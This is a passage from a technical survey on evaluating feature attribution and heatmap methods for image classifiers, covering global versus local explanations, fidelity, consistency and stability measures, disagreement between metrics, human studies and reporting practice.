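Even among data sets of ordinary images, scores on one do not necessarily generalise to others, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) found in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*. Results also vary with the network. On the same ImageNet mosaics, LIME had the highest average precision of all methods for ResNet50 but only the fifth highest for VGG11. Anyone choosing a method for a particular classifier should therefore test it on that classifier. Mosaics make this fairly easy, since they need only labelled photos.

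## Which measures suit one prediction, and which suit the whole model?

If a heatmap marks the horse in one photo, the classifier may still recognise other horses by the fence behind them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) therefore warns that individual heatmaps can't show that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. Showing this requires a global explanation, which covers a whole data set. Researchers disagree about whether the same measures suit both local and global explanations.

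### Global explanations of image models

A surrogate is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, that imitates the classifier. People can read its rules and treat them as an explanation of the whole classifier. Other global explanations combine the heatmaps of many photos, or score the importance of concepts such as "stripes" instead of pixels.

Averaging heatmaps is the easiest way to combine them, but it rarely works for photos. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse and others by the sails or the bow. The average of its ship heatmaps marks the centre of the image.

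A pixel position has no fixed meaning across a collection of photos. In a table of patient records, the third column may always hold the blood pressure, so its average importance is informative. But the pixel in row 100 and column 100 can show a sail in one photo and sky in the next. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) point out in *How Good is your Explanation?* that this also makes heatmaps of different photos hard to compare. Two maps may mark the same spot although the network used different features there, or mark different spots because the same feature appears in a different place.

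Average heatmaps can mislead even when the positions line up across images. Suppose a model decides half of its images by the left patch and the other half by the right patch, and removing the decisive patch lowers its score from 1 to 0. The correct heatmaps are (1, 0) for one half and (0, 1) for the other. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), is wrong for every image. A model that always gives each patch half the weight would have the same average heatmap, so the average can't be used to distinguish the two models.

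Clustering the heatmaps keeps such groups separate. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a method from Lapuschkin and colleagues, computes an LRP heatmap for every image, shrinks them all to the same small size and measures how similar each pair is. It then treats the heatmaps as points in a network, with stronger links between more similar ones, and finds groups with strong links inside and weak links to the rest. It estimates the number of groups from the network's eigenvalues, where a large jump from one to the next indicates well-separated groups. A person then inspects a few heatmaps from each group.

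Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to an older type of image classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise an image's local patterns statistically. For horse photos from the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset, SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps. One marked the horse and rider, one marked hurdles and other riding equipment, and two marked a source tag, a line of text in the corner of about a fifth of the horse photos. The researchers call such shortcuts "Clever Hans" strategies, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. SpRAy also showed that padding at the image borders helped a neural network to recognise aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed when they looked through heatmaps by hand.

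The two groups for the source tag differ only in whether their photos are upright or wide. Both show the same strategy, and SpRAy probably split it because the tag ends up in a different place in each format. So even clustering partly sorts heatmaps by position, and the number of clusters is not a reliable count of strategies.

Concept scores avoid this problem, because "stripes" means the same thing wherever the stripes are. Testers commonly compare a hidden layer's activity on photos of stripes with its activity on random photos. The direction that separates the two groups, called a concept activation vector, represents the concept, and the tester measures how strongly the model's output depends on it. Dembinsky and colleagues place concepts between local and global explanations, because detecting stripes in one photo is local but their overall contribution to the model's behaviour is global.

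### What fidelity means for each kind

Fidelity means something different for a surrogate than for a heatmap, as Yang, Du and Hu (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe. For a heatmap, the tester changes one image and watches the model's output. For a surrogate, the tester leaves the images alone and compares the surrogate's answers with the model's over a data set:

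average error = (1/n) × Σᵢ ℓ( g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ) )

Here f is the model, g is the surrogate, n is the number of images, and ℓ measures how far apart two answers are. If ℓ is 0 for the same class and 1 for different classes, the average error is the share of images on which the model and the surrogate disagree.

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose the model recognises cows by the meadow and the surrogate recognises them by their shape. If 95 of 100 cow photos show a meadow, the surrogate agrees with the model on those 95 and appears to be an excellent match, although it relies on a different feature. The two disagree only on the five photos of cows on beaches and roads. A heatmap test would expose the difference in any of the 95 meadow photos, because hiding the meadow changes the model's score and leaves the surrogate's almost unchanged.

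An average error also doesn't show how the errors are spread across images. A surrogate that is off by 0.1 on every image has the same average error as one that is perfect on 90% of the images and off by 1 on the rest. *EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) therefore also reports coverage, the share of cases that the surrogate predicts within a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.2, coverage is 100% for the first surrogate and 90% for the second.

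On Adult, a data set about income, a single linear surrogate had a lower average error on new cases than collections of local surrogates, but it covered only about 60% of the cases. Seppäläinen and colleagues' method picks a few local surrogates from several hundred and uses them together as a global explanation. On many of their twelve data sets, five local surrogates did about as well as 500.

These were all tables of numbers, and the method would be harder to use on photos. The user has to choose one of the five surrogates for each new case. Seppäläinen and colleagues choose the one that fits the most similar known case, but they acknowledge that similarity is hard to define for images.

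Combined heatmaps have no standard fidelity score, but a tester can make the same change in many images and compare the average effect with the map. In the example with two patches, removing the left patch from every image lowers the average score by 0.5, exactly as the average map predicts. But the map is off by 0.5 for each patch in any single image, an infidelity of 0.25, so it explains each individual prediction poorly.

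Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the source-tag strategy by editing photos. Cutting the tag out of horse photos made the classifier much less confident that they showed horses. Pasting it onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the clusters, which can only be as faithful as the heatmaps they were built from.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that a fidelity test for concepts has to rebuild the model's output from the concept scores. Earlier studies did this with complex surrogates, but explanations made of random concepts did not score worse than real ones, presumably because a flexible surrogate can rebuild the output from almost any set of numbers. The paper instead uses a linear surrogate and compares its output with the model's for all classes. By this measure, many concept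 explanations that look convincing are not faithful.

### Deleting components of CLIP

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, ran a local and a global version of the deletion test on the same model. The model was CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a piece of text. They split CLIP's internal representation of an image into components, learned patterns that often correspond to a recognisable idea. Only 64 of the 30,000 components are active for any one image, so zero is a natural value for a missing component. The relevance of component j is

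Rⱼ = aⱼ × ∂y/∂aⱼ

where aⱼ is how active the component is and y is the match between the image and the class name.

In the local version, they ranked the components separately for each photo, set the top ten to zero one after another and tracked the drop in y. In the global version, they averaged the relevance over 50 photos of a class and used that ranking for all of them. Averaging makes sense here because a component, unlike a pixel position, has roughly the same meaning in every photo. On 100 ImageNet classes, gradient-based relevance scores did well in both versions.

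The global ranking depended heavily on which photos were averaged. When the researchers averaged over 500 random photos instead of photos of the class, every method that uses such an average did much worse. This is unsurprising because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 500 random photos will often include no goldfish, and their average contains little information about what makes a goldfish. Logit Lens gave the best ranking in this test. It compares each component directly with the class name and needs no photos.

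Anyone reporting a global explanation therefore has to state which images it covers. The global test was also fairly easy, because Dreyer and colleagues used the same 50 photos to compute the ranking and to test it. The test doesn't measure how well the ranking works on new photos of the class.

The researchers tested one claim about the whole model more directly. A simple classifier, built on a medical version of CLIP to tell melanomas (a type of skin cancer) from other skin lesions, relied on components that represented a reddish background. When the researchers added red to the test images, its accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while its accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier had evidently learned to treat red as a sign that a lesion was not a melanoma.

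### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, define two measures that each have a local and a global version. Both ask whether an explanation, taken on its own, is enough to predict the model's answer. For an image x with explanation e(x),

local consistency = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ has the same explanation as x )

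local sufficiency = Pr( f(x′) = f(x), given that the explanation of x is also true of x′ )

where x′ is another image drawn at random from the data. The global version of each measure is the average of the local values over all images. "Consistency" here has nothing to do with run-to-run consistency.

Suppose a model labels landscapes, and its explanation for 100 photos is "contains a zebra". It labels 90 of them "savannah" and 10 "zoo". Local consistency is 0.9 for each savannah photo and 0.1 for each zoo photo. Another 100 photos also contain a zebra, but their explanation is "contains a fence", and the model labels them all "zoo". Local sufficiency for a savannah photo is 90/200 = 0.45, because most photos with a zebra get a different label. Global consistency over all 200 photos is 0.91, which does not reveal the ten photos with a local consistency of 0.1.

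Raw heatmaps don't suit either measure well. Measuring sufficiency requires a way to decide whether one image's explanation is also true of another, which a heatmap doesn't provide. Measuring consistency requires several images with the same explanation, but almost every photo has a different heatmap. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if all explanations are different, no finite sample can distinguish an explainer with perfect scores from one whose true scores are 0.5.

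In their experiments, one text explainer highlighted every word of each film review. Its consistency was 1 by definition, but the estimate was 0 because no two reviews were the same. The estimate for SHAP on the Adult data was 0.02, although they had proved that SHAP is perfectly consistent. Identical SHAP explanations imply identical outputs because the SHAP values and a fixed constant add up to the model's output.

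Simplifying the explanations makes some of them identical. Keeping only the sign of each SHAP value raised the estimate to 0.68 on the Adult data set, but only from 0 to 0.02 on a heart disease data set. The simplified explanation also contains less information than the original, so its score doesn't apply to the original. For photos, the tester would probably have to turn each heatmap into a statement such as "the zebra matters", and the result would depend on the list of objects used.

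The scores also change with the data. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult data set into two populations with different shares of high earners. Anchors, a method that explains predictions by simple rules, was the most consistent of four methods on one population, and SHAP was the most consistent on the other. Even a local score, which concerns a single prediction, needs a whole data set because it compares that case with others.

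### Stability of global explanations

Local stability tests change the image. A global explanation summarises many images, so the natural test is to change the data behind it. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied how much a concept's direction depends on which random photos the researcher draws for comparison. They found that its variance falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random photos. Going from 50 to 200 photos would therefore cut the variance to about a quarter and the typical error to about half.

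Another approach is to retrain the model on slightly different data. Fel and colleagues divided each data set into five parts, called folds, and trained five networks, each without one of the folds. For every image, they compared the heatmap from the network that had not seen it with the heatmaps from the other four. Comparing maps of the same image avoids the problem with pixel positions. Their measure, mean generalisability, is

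MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance between the two maps)

The first measure covers only pairs of networks that both classify the image correctly. The second, relative consistency (ReCo), measures whether the maps differ more when one of the two networks is wrong. ReCo is 1 if the distance between the maps perfectly separates these pairs from the pairs where both networks are right, and 0 if it doesn't separate them at all.

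On 50 ImageNet classes, RISE had a MeGe of 0.66 and plain gradient maps 0.40. The scale of these numbers doesn't match the distance Fel and colleagues say they used, which is 1 minus the absolute rank correlation. That distance is never more than 1, so MeGe should never be below 0.5. They also note that methods which multiply by the pixel values, such as Integrated Gradients, can get a higher MeGe just because both maps contain the same image.

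MeGe and ReCo both fell when Fel and colleagues added noise to the networks' weights or trained them with some wrong labels, while faithfulness correlation, a local fidelity measure, hardly changed. They conclude that fidelity alone doesn't make an explanation trustworthy. But a fidelity score should stay high if the heatmap correctly describes a bad network. MeGe and ReCo partly measure whether training produces networks that rely on the same evidence each time.

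The choice of network can matter more than the choice of attribution method. Fel and colleagues trained 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can never change by more than the input does. On CIFAR-10, the ReCo of SmoothGrad rose from 0.15 with ordinary networks to 0.90 with these, at similar accuracy. Training a different network doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

### Can a measure move from one level to the other?

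Rahnama argues that the classic tests of global explanations do not carry over to single predictions. One of these tests removes a feature from the entire data set and retrains the model. If accuracy falls from 90% to 84% without the blood pressure column, the importance of blood pressure should be 6 percentage points. This is a controlled experiment because only one thing changes. With heatmaps, each photo has its own important pixels, so there is no single column to remove. ROAR instead removes different pixels from each photo before retraining. Rahnama objects that this is no longer a controlled experiment, because the result also depends on the values that replace the removed pixels and on new relationships between those pixels.

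Rahnama's other example is surrogate fidelity, which cannot be applied directly to a local surrogate such as LIME's because LIME fits its linear model to altered copies of one image rather than to the original model's training data. This objection seems weaker, since the tester can compare the surrogate with the model on altered copies of the image, which is essentially what infidelity does.

Dembinsky and colleagues do not divide measures into local and global, because most can be adapted to either use. A test that tracks accuracy over a data set can track the logit for a single image instead, and local scores can be averaged into a global one. They sort measures by how much the test interferes with the model or the data. They argue that tests that retrain the model or randomise its weights can compare attribution methods in general, but do not show whether a particular heatmap is good.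 Rahnama gives a similar warning about retraining.

The average of local fidelity scores measures how good an attribution method's heatmaps typically are, not whether a global explanation is right. In the example with two patches, the individual maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) have perfect fidelity, and so does their average score, but the average map is wrong for every image. An average can also hide failures. A mean deletion score of 0.30 may come from maps that all score 0.30, or from a method that scores 0.10 on half the photos and 0.50, no better than a random order, on the other half.

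The table sorts the main measures by what they score. "Local, then averaged" means that each heatmap gets its own score, but researchers usually report the mean.

| Measure | Level | What the average hides |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, insertion, AOPC | Local, then averaged | Photos on which the map is no better than a random order |
| Infidelity, faithfulness correlation, IDSDS | Local, then averaged | Photos or classes with large errors |
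| Max-sensitivity, Lipschitz estimate | Local, then averaged | Single photos whose map jumps |
| Run-to-run consistency | Local, then averaged | Photos whose top pixels change with every run |
| Localisation scores, Focus | Local, then averaged | Classes for which the map marks the wrong object |
| Weight randomisation | Local comparison, then averaged to judge a method | Photos whose map stays the same |
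| ROAR, F-Fidelity | Global, one accuracy for all heatmaps of a method | Which heatmaps were wrong |
| Consistency and sufficiency (Dasgupta and colleagues) | Both, but the local score also needs other images | Small groups with the same explanation and different answers |
| Surrogate agreement | Global | Kinds of image on which the surrogate fails |
| Coverage | Global | How large the errors are outside the tolerance |
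| Deletion of components ranked by class | Global | Photos in which the class depends on unusual evidence |
| MeGe, ReCo | Local comparison, then averaged over images and retrained models | Whether the network or the attribution method caused the change |

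## Do the measures agree with each other and with people?

Two fidelity measures often give the best score to different heatmaps from the same set. No correct ranking is known, so a tester can't check directly which measure is right. But a measure with inconsistent results is no use for choosing a heatmap method, and a tester can detect inconsistency with checks from psychological testing, as Fresz and colleagues did with mosaics.

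### Checks from psychological testing

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) ran such checks on fidelity measures in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (86% accurate) and explained all 10,000 test images with four methods: gradient magnitudes, the gradient multiplied by the pixel values, DeepSHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP that shows only positive evidence. They used an edge detector as a control.

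They scored every map in three ways. The first was the AOPC, the average drop in the class probability as they removed 100 single pixels, about a tenth of the photo, starting with the most important. The second was the AOPC starting with the least important pixels, where a small drop is good. For the third, which they call faithfulness, they removed one pixel at a time and correlated the drops with the map's values. They replaced the removed pixels in two ways, with the data set's average colour and with random colours.

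The ranking of the methods depended on the order in which pixels were replaced and the colour used to fill them. When the most important pixels were replaced first, the gradient multiplied by the pixel values did best with the average colour, and DeepSHAP did best with random colours. When the least important pixels were replaced first, the ranking reversed. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best with both fills, although the edge detector ignores the network.

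Tomsett and colleagues see two reasons for the reversal. First, edge-like maps give low values to large areas of flat colour, and painting over such an area removes little that the network uses. Second, in maps with negative values, the "least important" pixels are those that count against the class. Removing them should raise the probability, but for 59% of the photos it was already above 0.99 and could hardly rise. On the 1,600 photos with a probability of at most 0.8, these maps did beat a random order.

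The ranking also varied from photo to photo. The table shows how closely the rankings for different photos agreed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Measure | Average colour | Random colours | Average colour, with edge control | Random colours, with edge control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, most important first | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
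| AOPC, least important first | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness (single pixels) | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value here is 0.48, which means that the rankings differed across photos about half as much as random rankings would. Even that value is partly due to the edge detector, which ranked low fairly consistently in this test.

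A low alpha doesn't prove that the measure is faulty. If DeepSHAP explains one photo best and the plain gradient explains another best, even a perfect measure would rank the methods differently on the two photos. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the network, the attribution method and the measure, and they present their results as an illustration from one network. Whatever the cause of a low alpha, we can't assume that the method with the best average score will be the best one for the next photo.

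Finally, they checked whether different measures favour the same photos. The correlation between faithfulness and the first AOPC was 0.00 for DeepSHAP and 0.34 for the gradient. The two AOPC scores had a correlation of 0.77 for DeepSHAP. Because a large drop is good in one test and bad in the other, this means that the photos with the best results in one tended to have the worst results in the other. Some photos probably lose their score easily whichever pixels the tester removes. Subtracting the result of a random map for the same photo, as Kuturin and colleagues did, removes much of this effect.

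### Useless maps and small disturbances

A fidelity measure should at least give a useless map a poor score. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) applied 14 measures to nine attribution methods and three trivial controls: random noise, the image's edges and a blob in the centre. It used 2,000 ImageNet photos with two networks and 2,000 CIFAR-10 photos with a third.

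None of the six fidelity measures ranked all three controls low in every case. Pixel flipping ranked random noise highly on ResNet-50, probably because scattered holes disturb a network so much. Another measure, which checks whether the score rises steadily as the tester adds increasingly important pixels, ranked the central blob best on one data set and worst on another. A good rank for the blob can be justified, since the main object in a photo is often near the centre, but this reason doesn't apply to random noise.

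The stability measures agreed with each other much better than the fidelity measures did. Average sensitivity and max-sensitivity ranked the methods almost identically on ImageNet, with a Kendall's tau of 0.91 on one network and 1.0 on the other, so reporting both adds little. No pair of fidelity measures correlated significantly on all the networks and data sets.

Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, tested the measures by disturbing the image or the network's weights. A good measure's scores should barely change after a small disturbance, which leaves the prediction unchanged, and should get worse after a large one, which changes the prediction. Each measure's grade is the average of four numbers between 0 and 1. Two come from a significance test of whether the scores changed. The third is the share of attribution methods that keep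 their rank after a small disturbance, and the fourth is the share of scores that get worse after a large one.

On ImageNet, the ten measures' grades ranged from 0.48 for faithfulness correlation to 0.70 for pixel flipping. Hedström and colleagues point out that none reached the ideal of 1, but a grade of 1 is practically impossible because one of the four numbers is an average p-value. If only chance separates the scores before and after a small disturbance, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Most of the measured values were close to 0.5.

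The share of ranks that stay the same after a small disturbance is more informative. It was about 0.71 for pixel flipping and 0.34 for faithfulness correlation. Randomly shuffling the three attribution methods compared would leave a third of the ranks unchanged on average, so faithfulness correlation ranked the methods on a given photo no more consistently than chance.

The test with large disturbances is easier to dispute, because a heatmap can be faithful to a scrambled network too.

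### Twenty measures at once

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, used 20 measures to compare 17 attribution methods on images, 3D scans and point clouds. For each method, they tested whether the ranks it received from different measures were closer together than random ranks would be. On images, the ranks were closer than random in most cases for KernelSHAP, GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP, but in only about 27% of cases for occlusion, DeepLIFT and two other methods. At the 10% significance level they used, about 10% of cases would pass the test by chance.

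Nine of the eleven fidelity measures agreed that KernelSHAP did poorly on images, ranking it between 13th and 17th. The ranks varied much more for the transformer method by Chefer and colleagues, which came first by pixel flipping and by ROAD, sixth by infidelity and 16th, nearly last, by faithfulness correlation.

Klein and colleagues therefore recommend ranking the methods by many measures and reporting both the average rank and its spread. The spread is useful, but the average depends on which measures are included. Pixel flipping, its patch version, deletion and ROAD all remove pixels in order of importance, so the average counts this idea at least four times.

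Agreement between measures also does not show that they are right. The three measures of complexity, which are supposed to give concise maps better scores, agreed almost perfectly. Yet Grad-CAM's maps scored as more complex than many noisy pixel maps, because the measures use each pixel's value separately, regardless of whether the important pixels form a connected area. Klein and colleagues doubt that people would judge the maps this way.

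The two large comparisons also disagree on whether rankings of explanation methods carry over between data sets and networks. Klein and colleagues found that they mostly do for the same kind of input, whereas Stassin and colleagues found that fidelity rankings varied enormously. This may be partly because Klein and colleagues ranked the methods by median scores over many photos, while Stassin and colleagues ranked them on each photo and then averaged the ranks.

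### Measures for class activation maps

*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, May 2026) examines measures commonly used for Grad-CAM and related methods. One of them, Average Drop, multiplies the image by the map, which darkens unmarked areas, and records how far the class probability falls. A map with the value 1 everywhere gets a perfect score because it leaves the image unchanged.

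A combined measure called ADCC was meant to prevent this. It adds coherency, the correlation between the map and a new map of the darkened image, and complexity, which is the map's average value:

ADCC = 3 / ( 1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − drop) )

A trivial map can still score well on ADCC. If a map is 0.5 almost everywhere and dimming the image by half leaves the probability unchanged, the drop is 0, the complexity is 0.5, and the coherency is 1 because the map is always the same, so ADCC is 3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75. On 1,000 ImageNet photos, such a map scored about as well as real ones. Domeniconi and colleagues replaced the last term in the denominator, which comes from the drop, with 1/ROAD to get ARCC. If ROAD is 0.01 for the trivial map, its ARCC is only about 0.03.

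They then compared the measures with known answers. They placed six kinds of shape on busy pictures from the "Where's Waldo?" books, so that the background was unrelated to the class, and treated the shape's pixels as the correct map. Average Drop had the weakest correlation with the correct answer, both on these images and on FunnyBirds. ARCC did best on the shapes and about as well as ROAD on FunnyBirds. Many of the shapes were small, so ARCC's lead on them may come partly from its complexity term, which rewards small maps.

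### Different questions under one name

Some disagreement would remain even if every measure were perfectly precise. Shanklin and colleagues show that a fidelity test involves three choices: which images to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results.

| Measure | Comparison | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The drop matches the map's prediction | Average squared error |
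| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of a fixed size removed | Drops rise and fall with the predictions | Correlation |
| AOPC | Top features removed step by step | The score falls early | Average |
| Comprehensiveness | Top features removed at once | The score falls | Single result |
| Sufficiency | Everything except the top features removed | The score stays high | Single result |

The table compares three maps for the earlier example of four features, where the full score is 20 and removing each feature alone lowers it by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The "top" features are the two that each map ranks highest. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness both measure a drop in the score, but a good map has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

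| Map | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each map does best on one measure. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but keeping only its top two features leaves a score of only 1. The second map's top two features are the pair that best preserves the score when kept alone, and the third map's top two are the pair whose removal lowers the score most.

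Shanklin and colleagues argue that such disagreements arise because the measures quantify different properties that are all called "faithfulness". Alternatively, the measures could be imprecise estimates of the same quantity, in which case better procedures would bring them together. The example supports the first explanation, because its numbers are exact and involve no sampling or strange images.

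Measures can also disagree because of measurement error. When a barely visible disturbance reorders a ranking, the change is hard to explain by differences in what the measures test. A tester can partly separate the two causes by repeating each measure with more random samples. If the gap between two measures shrinks, sampling error was part of the problem. If it stays, the measures probably test different properties, or one has a bias that more samples can't remove. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that the fill could belong to either category. Comparing a patch with black instead of grey changes what is measured, but it also adds an error if the network classifies the black squares as a crossword puzzle.

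If the questions differ, the choice between them has to depend on how the explanation will be used. Shanklin and colleagues give the example of the notices in which US lenders must tell rejected loan applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the score by 4. An applicant deciding what to correct first would want to know that, even if the Shapley values divide the score fairly.

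### Do better scores help people?

People may also fail to benefit from a heatmap that scores well. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, studied people who classified ImageNet photos and dog breeds with a network's help. Overall, heatmaps helped no more than showing the most similar training photos. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people who had the network's help and heatmaps did worse than the network alone. The heatmaps' automatic scores correlated poorly with how well people and the network performed together.

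Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested heatmaps from attribution methods with 1,150 participants in three realistic scenarios. The benefit of each method to people's understanding of the model varied widely between scenarios, so a single score is unlikely to predict a method's usefulness in all three.

*HIVE* (2021) showed nearly 1,000 participants explanations from Grad-CAM and three networks designed to be easier to explain. The explanations led people to trust predictions even when they were wrong, and were not distinct enough for people to tell right predictions from wrong ones. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that asking participants for fine-grained ratings of vague concepts is unreliable, and that the study did not accurately show how prototype networks, which compare parts of a photo with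 learned examples, reach a decision. The second objection doesn't affect the results for Grad-CAM.

These experiments used the networks and attribution methods of their time, so their results may not hold for current ones. The fidelity measures may still measure fidelity, because a faithful heatmap doesn't necessarily help a person judge a prediction. It may mark a terrier's ears whether the network predicts the right breed or the wrong one. The heatmap shows the person which part of the photo the network used, but not whether those ears belong to that breed. A similar training photo at least gives the person something to compare the ears with.

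Asking people whether they like or trust a map cannot replace measuring how well they perform with it. In the study by Bhusal and colleagues, people trusted the smoother maps more, even though the networks those maps explained were less accurate.

### What to report

Since one measure can reverse another's ranking, a study needs several measures that work differently. For example, deletion, infidelity and a test with known answers together give stronger evidence than deletion, ROAD and pixel flipping, which work similarly. Tomsett and colleagues also recommend comparing each new measure directly with older ones and looking for ways to trick it, such as using an edge detector to trick the test that alters the least important pixels first.

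Quantus, a widely used toolkit, makes the calculations easier to repeat by providing common code for many of the measures. But its *User guidelines* caution that the measures' original authors have not checked this code and that it may differ from theirs, often because they published neither their code nor all their settings. Results can also change considerably with how the tester alters the image, whether the program rescales the maps and whether it keeps negative values. To repeat a result, a reader therefore needs the settings as well as the toolkit's name.

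A study should report both the uncertainty of the average and the spread across photos, because a method that is clearly better on average can still score lower on many photos. On a ResNet18 and 1,000 ImageNet photos, Domeniconi and colleagues measured an average ARCC of 0.52 for LayerCAM and 0.37 for Grad-CAM++, two relatives of Grad-CAM. The standard deviations were about 0.3, so the 95% interval for each average is only about ±0.02, and LayerCAM is clearly better on average. But if the two scores for a photo were independent and normally distributed, LayerCAM would score higher on only about 64% of photos. Tomsett and colleagues also found precise averages and widely scattered individual scores, a scatter that earlier studies had hidden by reporting only the average.

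In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a checklist of ten items for studies that use heatmaps and similar explanations. The first seven describe how the researcher made the explanation:

- the model and the score it explains
- what counts as a feature, and any changes made for display
- the reference
- what it means for a feature to be missing
- the path or sampling scheme
- the axioms that the method satisfies
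- the number of samples, random seeds and remaining uncertainty

The other three concern the evidence: a randomisation test, at least one measure of fidelity and one of stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

Sarpong and Commey's one-paragraph example for an image classifier describes Integrated Gradients for the logit of a ResNet-50, with a blurred reference and 200 steps. It reports a passed weight test, a max-sensitivity of 0.18 at a radius of 0.02 and an insertion score of 0.74. This is enough to recompute the heatmap but not to judge the insertion score, because the example gives neither the fill used in the insertion test nor the score of a random order. The minimum of one fidelity measure is also too low, and elsewhere in the survey Sarpong and Commey advise using several and reporting where the measures disagree.
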